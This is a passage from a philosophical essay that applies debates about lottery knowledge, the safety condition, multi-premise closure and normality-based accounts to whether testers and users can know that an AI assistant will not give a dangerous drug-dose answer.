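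Vandenburgh's argument gives developers a reason to want inside information about the clinician's query. If they sampled the system's answers to her question in many wordings and after different earlier messages, they would learn how easily this answer could have been wrong.

### The rubbish chute

Many philosophers worry that excluding lottery knowledge in this way also excludes much ordinary knowledge. Sosa gives the example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building. She believes it will soon be in the basement, and she is right. It could have snagged on the way down, though this was very unlikely. Almost everyone agrees she knows where the bag will end up.

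In *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, Zhao (2020) sets out a dilemma that he attributes to John Greco. If error in a single close world makes a belief unsafe, the resident doesn't know that the bag will reach the basement, because the bag snags in a few close worlds. If error in a few close worlds is acceptable, her belief is safe, but so is the ticket holder's. Requiring stronger evidence doesn't help, just as raising the threshold didn't help reliabilists. Kelp (2017), in *Classical Invariantism and the Puzzle of Fallibilism*, says that this puzzle arises for theories on which inductive evidence alone can give knowledge. Dodd (2012), in *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries*, concludes that any version of the safety condition that explains why the ticket holder lacks knowledge also leads to scepticism.

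The tester has watched the assistant answer 3 million queries, far more than the number of bags anyone has watched go down a chute. If the resident knows where her bag will end up, it would be odd to say that the mere possibility of failure prevents the tester from knowing that the assistant won't fail on the next query. But if the strength of the tester's record is enough for knowledge, the lottery objection to reliabilism applies again.

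Pritchard distinguishes close from very close worlds to avoid the dilemma. He thinks a lottery win needs only a slight change, while many details would have to be different for a bag to snag in a chute with only a tiny defect. So a win is very close and a snag is not. On this view, the tester's position depends on how the assistant fails. If a different random seed is enough to cause a failure, she is like the ticket holder. If a failure requires an unusual combination of wording, earlier messages and settings, she is like the resident.

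Zhao objects with a case he calls Inflated Lottery Ball. Lottie picks three numbers from 1 to 100, including 13. She has about a one in 160,000 chance of winning, and concludes that she will lose. A few hours later, a strange chemical effect makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the machine's chute. She could now win only if somebody opened the machine, noticed the problem and fixed it. On Pritchard's version her belief has become safe, but it seems bizarre for her to come to know she will lose without new evidence or further thought.

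Suppose the tester predicts that the next answer about a dose will be right, and then, without telling her, an engineer installs a filter that blocks wrong doses. Her prediction becomes safe, but her test record is the same. If Lottie doesn't gain knowledge when the ball swells, the tester presumably doesn't gain it from the filter either. Zhao and Baumann (2020) also reject Pritchard's solution in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*. They argue that the problem threatens every current account that requires a belief to stay true in close possibilities, and that solving it would mean substantially rebuilding the safety approach.

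Sosa accepts the other side of the dilemma and says that the ticket holder knows she will lose. He thinks people deny this because they confuse safety with sensitivity. Her belief is safe, since it is true in most close worlds, but it is not sensitive, since she would still hold it if she were about to win. If he is right, the tester can also know that the next answer will be good. But Zhao points out that the belief about the rubbish bag is also safe but not sensitive, and hardly anyone denies that the resident knows. Sosa needs to explain why people confuse safety with sensitivity in one case and not the other.

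### Being aware of a possible error

Perhaps the ticket holder lacks knowledge because the odds, more than her own skill, explain why she is right. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal compares her to an archer who shoots metal arrows at a target with a powerful magnet behind it. The archer is nearly certain to hit the target, but doesn't deserve much credit for it. Zhao replies with the example of Amy, who spends half an hour working out her odds of winning and correctly concludes that she will lose. She deserves credit for this, but still doesn't seem to know that she will lose. The tester is like Amy, since designing and checking 3 million tests takes far more skill than predicting the next answer from the result.

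Zhao proposes that a person knows something only if her belief is true in most close worlds and she does not *believe* that there is a close world in which it is false. Someone who relies on lottery odds fails the second condition, because she thinks she could easily win. The resident normally doesn't think that her bag could easily snag. Zhao argues that adding the second condition isn't ad hoc, because people can lose knowledge this way in other cases. For example, someone who sees a red object can stop knowing that it is red if she comes to believe, falsely, that a red light is shining on it.

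The condition doesn't require a person to think she is infallible. Zhao says that knowing that memory sometimes fails is not enough to violate it, since she also has to think of a specific way she could easily be wrong now. He also thinks that someone can know that a monkey at a keyboard won't type out *War and Peace*, even if she has thought about the possibility, because she regards it as remote.

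The implication for the tester is less clear. If she knows only that the assistant fails on one query in 2 million, she may be like someone who knows that memory is fallible. If she also knows that another seed could have produced "2500", she has a specific and apparently close error in mind, so she doesn't know that the answer will be right. The clinician, who has never heard of seeds, could satisfy the condition with less information. This is uncomfortable because a developer who explained the risks honestly could take away her users' knowledge without changing their chance of a wrong answer.

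Zhao considers a related problem, in which a five-year-old believes his mother when she says that his lottery ticket will lose. He doesn't understand lotteries, and she is relying only on the odds. He isn't aware of any close error, but he doesn't seem to know that he will lose. Zhao suggests either that the boy can't learn from his mother what she doesn't know herself, or that he doesn't understand well enough what she has told him. On the first suggestion, a user who relies only on the tester's word that the assistant won't fail can't know this unless the tester does.

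### A safe belief that may not be knowledge

Unlike Inflated Lottery Ball, Ochoa's *Intergalactic Lottery* doesn't depend on an accident that happens after the belief is formed. Every five thousand years, a federation of planets holds a lottery for a place on a planet called Paradise. Each ticket number has one digit for every planet, and each planet selects its digit by an enormous process that takes nearly five thousand years. One planet lets fungus grow on gigantic platforms until the shape of a digit appears. Annie concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost, and she is right.

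Annie's reasoning is the same as any other ticket holder's, so if they don't know they will lose, neither does she. But if her number differs from the winning one in every digit, she could have won only if every planet's process had ended differently. Ochoa argues that a world so different from the actual one can't be close, which makes Annie's belief safe.

We could widen the range of close worlds until it includes one in which Annie wins. Ochoa replies that Annie also knows where in her office she left her ticket, although her boyfriend might have moved it. A world in which he moved it is far more like the actual one than a world in which she wins, so any range wide enough to make her lottery belief unsafe would also take away her knowledge of where the ticket is. We might instead reply that Annie could easily have held the winning ticket, and the same reasoning would then have led her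 to a false belief. Ochoa changes the story so that families have passed down their numbers for thousands of years, and Annie could not easily have had the winning one.

How distant these worlds are is debatable. A tiny change thousands of years ago might have led to a very different pattern of fungus, so a defender of the safety condition could say that each digit could easily have been different. Even then, Annie's ticket would win only if the right change happened on every planet. Ochoa accepts that her case isn't a counterexample if lottery beliefs fail to be knowledge for some reason other than luck, such as a lack of justification. At most, the case shows that the safety condition doesn't fully explain why lottery beliefs aren't knowledge. It doesn't show that knowledge can be unsafe.

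The clinician's safe query raises the same issue. The assistant could have given the wrong dose only if months of training had gone differently, so a tester's belief that it would give the right one is safe. But suppose the tester knows nothing about the cutoff or the drug guides and relies entirely on the overall failure rate. Her reasoning is then no better than Annie's. If Annie doesn't know that she has lost, then for a tester to know that a system won't fail, the system must be robust and she must have evidence that it is.

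Zhao (2026), in *Solving the Lottery Problem*, argues more generally that our judgements about lottery beliefs don't consistently follow what happens in any specified set of possibilities. He turns instead to *explanationism*, roughly the view that a person knows something when she believes it because it is true.

### An unsafe belief that seems to be knowledge

The opposite kind of counterexample would be a belief that is knowledge although it could easily have been false. In Comesaña's proposed example, Judy stands at a crossroads and tells guests that the party is down the left road. If she sees Michael, she will tell him the same thing and then phone the host, who will move the party. A guest almost dresses up as Michael but decides against it, asks Judy the way, and believes her. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong.

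In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus (2012) agrees that the guest knows, but thinks the guest's belief is safe because the danger had passed before he asked. Bogardus compares the guest to a man who finds his gas mask just as poisonous gas comes under the door. The man nearly didn't find it, but he can breathe safely once he has it on.

If this is right, the clinician's belief about the dose might also be safe once the software has drawn the right token. But Ellen's ticket had already lost when she thought about the odds, so by the same reasoning it was no longer in danger of winning. To explain why she doesn't know, a defender of the safety condition has to count worlds in which the lottery draw went differently, even though it is over.

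In Bogardus's own counterexample, the danger is still present when the person forms her belief. Smith has an extremely accurate atomic clock in her office. A radioactive isotope beside it could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she walks in at 8:22, while the clock is still working, and reads the right time from it. Bogardus thinks that she knows the time, because nothing has yet gone wrong with the clock. But her belief is unsafe, because the clock could easily have frozen already, and if it had and she had come in a minute later, she would have formed a false belief. He compares the clock to a bridge that is as strong as ever but unsafe to cross because Godzilla is rampaging nearby.

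A defender could reply that Smith's belief is safe, though it could easily have become unsafe. Bogardus answers that the danger is already present when she looks at the clock. If the isotope were also wired to a bomb under her chair, he argues, nobody would say she was safe sitting there. But people who think Smith was simply lucky to look when she did, as the woman with the stopped clock was, can reject his claim that she knows.

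If Bogardus is right, a failure that nearly happened doesn't always prevent knowledge. Suppose a faulty memory chip will soon make the assistant answer "2500", but the clinician asks while the assistant is still working properly. She could know the dose from its answer, just as Smith could know the time from a clock that still works. This doesn't help the tester much, because she is predicting whether the assistant *will* fail. She would have to know that the chip will last until the next query, and the test record contains no evidence about that.

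Bogardus excludes Williamson's version from his argument. Williamson thinks that to decide which cases are similar enough to matter, we have to use our judgement about whether someone knows. He can therefore answer any apparent counterexample by saying that the error wasn't in a similar enough case. For the same reason, a developer can't use his version to find out whether she knows that her system will not fail, since she would need a view on whether she knows before she could decide which possible failures were similar enough.

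## Objective chance and many beliefs held at once

On an ordinary day the clinician is one of millions of people using the assistant, and each may believe that it will not fail on their own query. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio argue that when enough people hold beliefs like this at once, defenders of the safety condition have trouble explaining how any of these beliefs can be knowledge.

Their argument is about objective chance, so suppose that the software takes each random seed from undetermined physical noise after the user sends her query. Suppose also that every query then has a one in a million chance of getting a dangerous answer, which is the highest failure rate that the developers' clean tests do not rule out, and that no query affects the result of another.

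### Why some possible failures must be remote

Most physicists now think the world is indeterministic, and if they are right, almost any belief about the future has some chance of being false. One response is to accept that nobody knows anything about the future. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio treat this as a last resort, partly because the same doubts would probably spread to the present and the past. Another response is to hope that the world turns out to be deterministic, but then whether people know ordinary things would depend on the future of physics. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio instead look for a way people can know things that have some chance of being false.

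For a defender of the safety condition, this means that some outcomes with a positive chance do not happen in any close world. Suppose instead that every outcome with a positive chance happened in some close world. The clinician believes that the assistant will answer her properly, and there is a one in a million chance that it won't. She already holds this belief, so she holds it in every world that branches off from this moment, including those in which the answer is dangerous. At least one of those worlds would be close, so she could easily have been wrong and wouldn't know that the assistant will answer properly. Similarly, someone who has just dropped a marble wouldn't know that it will land on the floor, since it might tunnel through. Nobody would know anything about a future that involves chance.

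So the defender has to say that some branching worlds are not close. That could protect the clinician's knowledge if a one in a million failure is among the remote outcomes. But small chances add up over many queries, and there are two separate arguments that this causes trouble.

### The argument from multi-premise closure

Suppose a nurse knows that the dose of a drug is 5 milligrams per kilogram and that her patient weighs 50 kilograms. She works out that the patient needs 250 milligrams, and it seems obvious that she now knows this too. *Multi-premise closure* is the principle that whoever knows several claims and competently deduces another from them also knows the deduced claim. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* distinguishes this from the weaker principle that covers only deductions from one known claim. Williamson supports multi-premise closure in *Probability and Danger* by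 pointing to mathematics, whose main role in science is to extend knowledge by deduction.

Suppose a tester knows, of each of ten million queries, that the assistant will not fail on it. She combines these claims one at a time and concludes that it will not fail on any of them. By multi-premise closure, she knows that conclusion. But the objective chance that it is true is only about 0.0045 percent. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think a theory is seriously flawed if it implies that people can know such improbable things.

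A low chance of being true doesn't always prevent a claim from being known. Suppose Suzy uses the name "Lucky" for whoever will win a lottery with a million tickets. She knows before the draw that Lucky will win. If John wins, then on a standard view of names her belief was about John, whose chance of winning was one in a million. Yet she ran no risk of error, because if someone else had won, "Lucky" would have been that person's name. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio therefore propose that a person can't know something if her *belief* has a low chance of turning out true (setting aside people with special access to the future, such as time travellers). This proposal allows that Suzy knows Lucky will win, because her belief was certain to turn out true, but it rules out knowledge for the tester, whose belief about ten million queries is almost certain to turn out false.

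One reply is to reject multi-premise closure. Another is to limit how much one person can know at a time, so that there is a high chance that everything she knows is true. Under either reply, the tester would not know that the whole run will be free of failures. Neither reply would answer the other argument, in which nobody deduces anything and each person needs only one belief.

### The argument from high chance

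If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, it could easily break down. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio generalize this into the *High Chance – Close Possibility Principle*, which says that if an event has a high chance of happening at some moment, it happens in some close world that branches off from the actual world at that moment. The principle is much weaker than the claim that everything with a positive chance happens in some close world, and it is hard to reject without changing what "could easily" means.

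Their example is a world in which a huge number of people have each just dropped a marble. For users of the assistant, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ten million people each send one query at the same moment. Each believes that the assistant will not fail on their own query, and as it happens, all of them are right.
2. Suppose that all of them know this.
3. Then no user is wrong in any close world, so there is no close world in which the assistant fails on any of the queries.
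4. But the chance that it fails on at least one of them is about 99.9955 percent.
5. By the principle, it therefore fails on at least one of them in some close world.
6. So it can't be true that all ten million users know.

This shows only that at least one user doesn't know. But the users all face the same chance of failure, and we can suppose that their evidence is equally good, so it would be arbitrary to say that some know and others don't. If either all of them know or none do, then none of them knows.

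The argument weakens as the number of users falls. For a million users, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent, and it isn't clear whether that counts as high. For 1,000 users, the chance is 0.1 percent, and the principle gives no reason to think that a failure is close. If "high" means more likely than not, the argument begins to apply at about 693,000 users.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio note that the events don't have to be independent, as long as each failure is unlikely and it is likely that at least one will occur. But it matters how much the failures cluster. Suppose one random draw decides the answers to all ten million queries, with a one in a million chance that they are all dangerous. Each user faces the same risk as before, but there is only a one in a million chance that anybody gets a dangerous answer, so the argument doesn't apply. It would be strange if a user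 could know that her own answer will be safe when a failure would also harm everyone else, but not when it would harm only her.

The argument also needs an addition if the software has already produced the answers and the users just haven't read them. The chance that a given answer is bad is then 0 or 1. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a similar case in which people believe at 12:01 that marbles dropped at noon, where they couldn't see them, are now on the floor. They suggest that what had a high chance of happening a moment ago can still be a close possibility now. For example, someone who was sure she would win a lottery, and has just won it, could easily have been wrong even though the draw is over.

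### Whether other people's queries can matter

In the example, the other 9,999,999 users change neither a user's chance of a bad answer nor her evidence, so it is hard to see how they could stop her from knowing that her answer will not be bad. In a real system, other people's queries can affect her answer by changing the order in which a processor adds numbers. Other users can also give her evidence, for example by reporting a dangerous answer.

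If they could, the clinician would have to accept claims like "I would have known that the assistant would get this right if fewer people had been logged in." Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio find such claims odd but consider what would follow from accepting them. There would be a limit on what everybody knows at one time, because all of it together must have a high chance of being true. If "high" means at least 95 percent, at most about 51,000 users could know that the assistant won't fail on their query, and only if nobody knew anything else that had a chance of being false. People's knowledge that their marbles will land and that their friends will arrive on Tuesday would count toward the same limit. There would also be no sensible way to decide which 51,000 users have the knowledge.

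Real assistants differ from marbles in this last respect, because people who ask for poems may have better grounds for expecting a good answer than people who ask about doses. But there may be millions of questions about doses, and unless the developers can tell which are riskier, the same problem arises for the people who ask them, because they are all in the same position.

### Allowing a few errors

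Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe three main ways for a defender of the safety condition to avoid scepticism. One is to require only that a belief be true in *most* close worlds. Each user can then know that her own answer will be good, because although somebody gets a dangerous answer in most close worlds, it is nearly always somebody else.

On this view, people could also know that their lottery tickets will lose. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio aren't sure that this is a drawback, because so much of what people think they know involves similar risks. They are more concerned that multi-premise closure fails. Two claims can each be true in most close worlds without both being true in most of them. A clinician could then know that the dose is 250 milligrams and that, if it is, she should give the patient two tablets, deduce that she should give two tablets, and still not know that she should.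 Even very simple decisions usually rest on two premises like these.

Another problem is that this version no longer excludes the kind of luck found in Gettier cases. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a pyromaniac who believes that a match will light because it is dry and the brand has always worked. This match is a rare one that friction wouldn't light, but a freak burst of radiation lights it. Her belief is true in most close worlds, where the match lights normally, but she doesn't seem to know that it will light. Something similar could happen to the clinician if the software made an unlucky draw of "2500" and a fault in her screen then hid the last zero. She would get the right dose, as she does in most close worlds, but only because of two freak events.

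Pritchard's stricter version, which allows no errors in *very* close worlds, may not protect these users if a different seed is enough to cause a failure.

### Looking only at one person or one belief

The argument treats each world as close or remote as a whole. But when people ask whether the clinician could easily have been wrong, they normally care about what could have happened to *her*. A defender can therefore replace possible worlds with what David Lewis called *centered worlds*, which are possible worlds with a particular place and time picked out. The clinician then knows only if there is no close centered world in which she occupies that place and is wrong. If closeness gives special weight to what she believes, someone else's dangerous answer needn't affect whether she knows.

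The same problem arises for one person with many beliefs. Suppose a safety officer has a separate belief about each of ten million queries. It is highly likely that at least one of them is false, so by a version of the same principle she could easily be wrong about one of them. Since she has the same evidence for each belief, it seems that none of them is knowledge. But if she had formed beliefs about only a thousand queries, all of those beliefs could have been knowledge.

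Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider giving more weight to beliefs that matter in a person's life. This leads to claims like "I know that my friend Bill will live through the night, but not that Fred will, because I don't care about Fred." It also wouldn't help someone with enough friends, because the beliefs about all of them would matter.

A more promising approach is to judge each belief separately. Whether the safety officer knows that query 412 won't fail then depends only on whether that belief could easily have been false, however many others she has. Her belief that *none* of the queries will fail has a 99.9955 percent chance of being false, so it could easily be false and isn't knowledge. This approach gives up multi-premise closure, because she may know each of the ten million claims without knowing what she deduces from them. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this loss "far from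 devastating" and consider the approach a serious option.

For AI deployments, centering on beliefs gives the most sensible results of the three proposals. It allows someone to know that one answer will be good without knowing that a billion will be. But it doesn't show that the clinician knows the answer to her own query will be good, because the possibility of a different seed may make her belief unsafe even when nobody else is using the assistant.

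### Williamson's reply

The remaining option is to deny that likely events always happen in some close world. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think this weakens one of the main reasons for accepting the safety condition. The condition was attractive because it connected knowledge with ordinary ideas of danger, and it is hard to deny that something with a high chance of happening is in danger of happening.

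Williamson nevertheless takes this option. He begins his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* by agreeing that some of the central problems arise for "all but the most extreme theories of knowledge", so abandoning the safety condition wouldn't solve them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes two ideas of safety. A person is safe from something on the first if the risk of it is small, and on the second only if there is *no* risk of it, meaning that it doesn't happen in any close world.

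He argues that the ordinary idea is the "no risk" one, because it makes two natural inferences valid:

- She was shot, so she was not safe from being shot.
- She was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, so she was safe from being shot.

If safety meant small risk, both inferences would be invalid, because someone who has been shot may have faced only a small risk beforehand, and several small risks can add up to a large one. If safety means no risk, both are valid. The actual world is close to itself, so if someone was shot, there is a close world in which they were shot. And if no close world contains a shooting by X, Y, Z or anyone else, no close world contains a shooting.

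The inference about several gunmen is less persuasive when there are ten million of them, each with an independent one in a million chance of hitting her. Most people would say she was in great danger. Williamson can still say the inference is valid, provided there was at least one gunman she wasn't safe from. But the gunmen are all equally dangerous, so presumably she wasn't safe from any of them. If a one in a million chance of being hit means she wasn't safe from a gunman, it is hard to see why the same chance of a wrong dose wouldn't make the clinician's belief unsafe.

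Applied to knowledge, the "no risk" idea gives Williamson multi-premise closure. If there is no close world in which the assistant fails on the first query, none in which it fails on the second, and so on, there is none in which it fails on any of them. Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. Sharon and Spectre explain in *Epistemic Closure Under Deductive Inference* that whatever she knows therefore has an epistemic probability of 1, since her evidence includes it. The conjunction of any number of claims she knows also has an epistemic probability of 1, although its objective chance may be close to zero. Williamson accepts this in *Probability and Danger*, holding that in extreme cases people know truths that are objectively improbable.

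His idea that a world may be remote because something in it goes against a trend is hard to apply here. A failure on any one query goes against the trend, since almost every answer is good. Over ten million queries, though, about ten failures are expected, so a run with no failures also goes against the trend. It is unclear why the trend for single queries should determine which worlds are close when the belief is about the whole run.

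### A deployment that happens not to fail

Suppose that, improbably, the assistant gets through all ten million queries without a failure. On Williamson's view, a tester could have known in advance that it would, but only under strict conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person safely believes a combination of claims only if her basis for it includes safely believing each of them. The tester would therefore have to derive her prediction from safe beliefs about all the individual queries, most of which she can't identify beforehand.

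The tester's beliefs about those queries also can't rest on the failure rate alone. Williamson still denies that someone can know from the odds that her lottery ticket will lose, though the encyclopedia reports that he is open to her knowing it on another basis, such as a deduction from other things she knows about the future. If the answers really depend on random draws, it isn't obvious what other basis the tester could have.

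Even a tester who met these conditions couldn't make much use of her knowledge. Imagine 22,000 deployments of this size, each with a tester who reasons the same way. On average, about one would have no failures. That tester may have known that hers wouldn't fail, while the other 21,999 or so were wrong, and nothing in their evidence beforehand would have distinguished her from them. Williamson's view therefore gives a developer no reason to expect that she is the one who knows. For a day of a billion queries at the same failure rate, a run without failures is so improbable that we would never need to ask whether a tester had known there would be none.

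His view is more useful to individual users. If ten of the ten million get dangerous answers, those ten didn't know that their answers would be good. The others may still have known that theirs would be, if a failure on their own query wasn't a close possibility.

Risk can also accumulate over the steps of one long piece of reasoning. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that Suzy makes a million deductions in a row, with a one in a million chance of a mistake at each step. She has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake, but this time every step is correct. If deduction from a single known claim always gives knowledge, she knows the final conclusion. John, who can't follow the reasoning and believes whatever she concludes, doesn't seem to know it. Yet his belief is true in the same close worlds as hers, so the safety condition doesn't explain the difference. A user who accepts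 the last line of an assistant's long calculation without checking it is in much the same position as John.

This case threatens the safety condition less than the case of the ten million users does, because how close a possibility of error is can change over time. Suppose that yesterday someone was very likely to drug a man at noon today and make him hallucinate a tree, but that person died overnight. When the man sees a real tree at noon, he can still know that it is there, despite yesterday's danger. Similarly, a high chance of error before Suzy starts doesn't prove that she could easily be wrong by the time she finishes.

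### The case against multi-premise closure

Sharon and Spectre argue that the principle's consequences are bad enough that we should give it up, but they also show that doing so is harder than it looks. Many philosophers are willing to abandon it for long combinations of claims but still want to say that people can extend their knowledge by *modus ponens*, the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". These positions are inconsistent. Suppose the tester knows that the first answer will be good (p) and that the second will be good (q). She also knows, by logic alone, that "if p, then (if q, then both p and q)". Applying modus ponens once gives her "if q, then both p and q", and applying it again gives her "both p and q". She can then add the third answer in the same way, and so on, until she has combined everything she knows. So if modus ponens always extends knowledge, she can know that all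 ten million answers will be good.

Sharon and Spectre think that anyone who allows knowledge to involve some uncertainty should deny that applying modus ponens to known premises always gives knowledge of the conclusion. A person who is rationally 70 percent confident in each of two independent premises may be entitled to only 49 percent confidence in the conclusion. Deductions from a single premise avoid this problem, but Sharon and Spectre think most informative reasoning combines several things a person knows. The alternative is to deny that the premises are uncertain, and they regard Williamson's theory as the most developed attempt to do so.

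Sharon and Spectre first object that Williamson's theory has trouble separating marbles from lottery tickets. Suppose there are so many marbles in the world that if people dropped them all, at least one would probably tunnel through the floor, but in fact none will. Does someone who knows only the chances know that none will tunnel? If she doesn't, then on Williamson's theory there should be some marble about which she could easily be wrong, but nothing determines which one. If she does, we can set up a lottery in which each ticket corresponds to a group of marbles and wins if one of them tunnels, and she would know that every ticket will lose. Sharon and Spectre report that Williamson accepted this consequence in conversation, even though he denies that people know such things about ordinary lotteries.

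The assistant becomes the same kind of lottery if its developers promise a prize to anyone who gets a dangerous answer. A user who knows that the assistant won't fail on her query can then deduce that she won't win. It would be strange to say that the offer of a prize takes away her knowledge about the answer, and almost as strange to say that she now knows she will lose a lottery.

Another objection is that, on Williamson's theory, the tester in the run without failures could know that no failure will occur while also knowing that the chance of a run without failures is 0.0045 percent. If people may assert what they know, she could properly say, "The assistant is almost certain to fail today, but it won't." What she knows would also support conflicting actions. Suppose she should cancel the human review of answers if there will be no failures, and keep it otherwise. She would cancel it if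 she acted on her knowledge that there will be none, but keep it if she acted on her knowledge of the chances. Sharon and Spectre point out that this conflict would remain even if she knew exactly what she knew.

The theory also conflicts with the idea behind Lewis's Principal Principle. The principle says, roughly, that a person who knows the objective chance of a future event should be exactly that confident that it will happen, unless she has evidence about the outcome itself. Williamson can say that the tester has such evidence, because her knowledge of how each query will go is part of her evidence. Sharon and Spectre call this "a technical victory at best", since the point of the principle was to keep people's confidence in line with known chances.

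Sharon and Spectre raise a related problem about learning from experience. Before the tester knows that the next answer will be good, the epistemic probability that it will be good is below 1, and each clean test raises it a little. Once she knows, the probability is exactly 1. So if a test record can ever give her this knowledge, the probability must jump to 1 at some test, even though that test was no different from the one before. Williamson can explain the jump by saying that she began to know at that point. Sharon and Spectre object that this reverses the explanation, because the strength of her evidence was supposed to explain why she knows.

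Sharon and Spectre acknowledge that none of this refutes Williamson, and his theory preserves the natural idea that deduction extends knowledge. But the way it preserves that idea allows a tester to know that no failure will occur in ten million queries while also knowing that a failure is almost certain. Giving up multi-premise closure seems better than accepting this, particularly since deductions from a few very reliable premises would still nearly always lead to the truth. If two premises each have a one in a million chance of being false, a conclusion that follows from them has at most a two in a million chance of being false.

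For the same reason, giving it up does little to settle the clinician's case. She deduced from the dose and the answer on her screen that the assistant had answered her query correctly, and combining those two premises adds almost no risk. Anyone who thinks she knows the dose but can't know that the assistant got it right needs an objection other than accumulated risk.

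## Accounts that rule out abnormal outcomes

A failure that depends on one random draw is a problem for defenders of the safety condition, however rare the failure is, because the possibility of a different draw seems so close. Other philosophers hold that a person can know an outcome won't happen if it would be *abnormal* enough given her evidence, but they disagree about what makes an outcome abnormal. A clean test record can sometimes give knowledge that a system will not fail if a very low probability is enough to make failure abnormal, but probably can't do so alone if an abnormal outcome must also need a special explanation.

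### An agent that tries until it succeeds

In *Knowing Against the Odds*, Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne derive a strange result that anyone who thinks people can know about a future involving chance has to accept. In their example, a man will flip up to 1,000 fair coins one after another, stopping as soon as one lands heads. We seem to know that he won't flip the last coin, since he would first have to get 999 tails in a row. But this conflicts with another claim that seems true, that if he might flip a particular coin, for all we know, then it might land tails, for all we know.

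The same conflict arises for an AI agent that retries a task. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some code. The agent writes a repair, runs a set of checks, and tries again if they fail, up to 1,000 times. Each attempt has a 90 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, and the programmer knows this. (Real agents often repeat their mistakes, so the independence is an idealization.) The chance that the first 999 attempts all fail is about 2 in 10^46. Four claims then seem true:

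1. She knows that there will be no 1,000th attempt.
2. If she knows that an attempt won't take place, she knows that the one before it won't fail, since the agent would try again if it did.
3. If she knows that an attempt won't fail, she knows that it won't take place, since it would probably fail if it did.
4. She doesn't know that there will be no first attempt.

If we start from the 1,000th attempt and apply claims 2 and 3 repeatedly, we reach the conclusion that she knows the first attempt won't take place. But it will take place, so at least one of the four claims is false.

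Dorr and colleagues reject claim 3. There must then be some attempt that the programmer knows won't fail, although she doesn't know that it won't take place and it would very probably fail if it did. They think that rejecting claim 1 instead would force us to give up too much knowledge. A maple leaf in autumn may be very likely to survive any given hour, but if we know anything about the future, we know that it will be off the tree by February. Someone could use the same argument, hour by hour, to conclude that we don't know this. Settling for justified belief doesn't help, because a parallel puzzle arises for it.

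They keep a weaker principle. If the man *will* flip a certain fair coin, then for all we know it will land tails. Similarly, if an attempt will take place, the programmer doesn't know that it won't fail. Suppose the agent, against the odds, reaches its 1,000th attempt and succeeds. The programmer's earlier belief that the 1,000th attempt wouldn't fail was true and almost certain, but on this principle it wasn't knowledge.

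More generally, Dorr and colleagues are attracted to the view that nobody can know an outcome won't happen if it has, or will have, a substantial chance of happening. At a failure rate of one in a million, this rules out knowing that a billion queries will all go well, but it presumably doesn't rule out knowing that the next one will. They also suggest that if a possible sequence of fair coin flips differs from the actual one at a single flip, then for all we know it will happen. They apply this only to fair coins. If it also held for very biased ones, it would rule out knowing even that the next query will go well.

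### A ranking based on probability

Dorr and colleagues' argument shows that there must be a first attempt the programmer can rule out, but doesn't show which it is. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, offer a way to calculate it. They begin with a *question*, which divides the possibilities into answers. For the programmer, the question might be which attempt will succeed. They then define three terms:

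- The *likeliness* of a possibility is the probability, on a person's evidence, of the answer that is true in it. One possibility is at least as normal as another if it has at least as high a likeliness.
- The *typicality* of a possibility is the probability, on her evidence, that things are no more normal than they are in that possibility.
- A possibility w is *sufficiently more normal* than a possibility v if 1 − (typicality of v)/(typicality of w) ≥ t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1.

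A person's knowledge then rules out every possibility that is sufficiently less normal than the actual one. The most normal possibilities always have a typicality of 1, so if one of them is actual and t is 0.99, she can rule out every possibility with a typicality of 0.01 or less. On another version of the model, she can rule out somewhat more when the actual outcome is a little abnormal, but the two versions agree when the true answer is one of the most probable.

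Goodman and Salow apply this threshold to a fair coin flipped until it lands heads. The typicality of a first head on flip n is the probability that it takes at least n flips to get heads, which is 1/2^(n−1). This is 1/64 for the seventh flip and 1/128 for the eighth. If the coin lands heads on the first flip, an observer could have known beforehand that it would land heads within seven flips.

For the programmer, the typicality of success on attempt n is 0.9^(n−1), which first falls below 0.01 at the 45th attempt. If the agent succeeds on the first attempt, she could have known that there would be no 45th attempt, and so that the 44th wouldn't fail, but not that there would be no 44th. Dorr and colleagues accept this strange result. The word "know" is too vague to have a boundary at exactly 44, and a threshold other than 0.01 would move the boundary.

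Normality also has an advantage over closeness. Closeness seems to be symmetric, meaning that if one world is close to another, the second is close to the first. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, argue that this is a problem for a simple theory on which people know whatever their evidence safely indicates. Suppose a dangerous answer looks just like a good one, but worlds with good answers aren't close to worlds with dangerous ones. A user who gets a good answer can then know that it is good. But by symmetry, a user who gets a dangerous answer could know that it is dangerous, although she has exactly the same evidence. Normality avoids this problem because a bad answer can be sufficiently less normal than a good one without the reverse being true. Defenders of the safety condition could adopt a kind of closeness that isn't symmetric, but they would have to explain it.

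### From coins to queries

Goodman and Salow don't discuss AI systems, but we can apply their definitions to the assistant. Suppose a tester knows that the assistant has a one in a million chance of failing on each query, independently of the others, and that t is 0.99. The question is "Will the assistant fail on any of these N queries?", and in fact it won't.

As long as "no" is the more probable answer, the actual possibility has a typicality of 1. A possibility in which some query fails has a typicality equal to the aggregate failure rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N. She can therefore rule out a failure if

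1 − [1 − (1 − p)^N] ≥ 0.99, or (1 − p)^N ≥ 0.99

With p at one in a million, this holds for N up to 10,050. The tester can know that the assistant won't fail in one user's year of 1,000 queries, but can't know that it won't fail in the firm's 100,000. A threshold of 0.9 would raise the limit to about 105,000, which is enough to cover the firm's queries, and a threshold of 0.999 would lower it to 1,000. The model doesn't determine which threshold is right, and Goodman and Salow use several in their examples.

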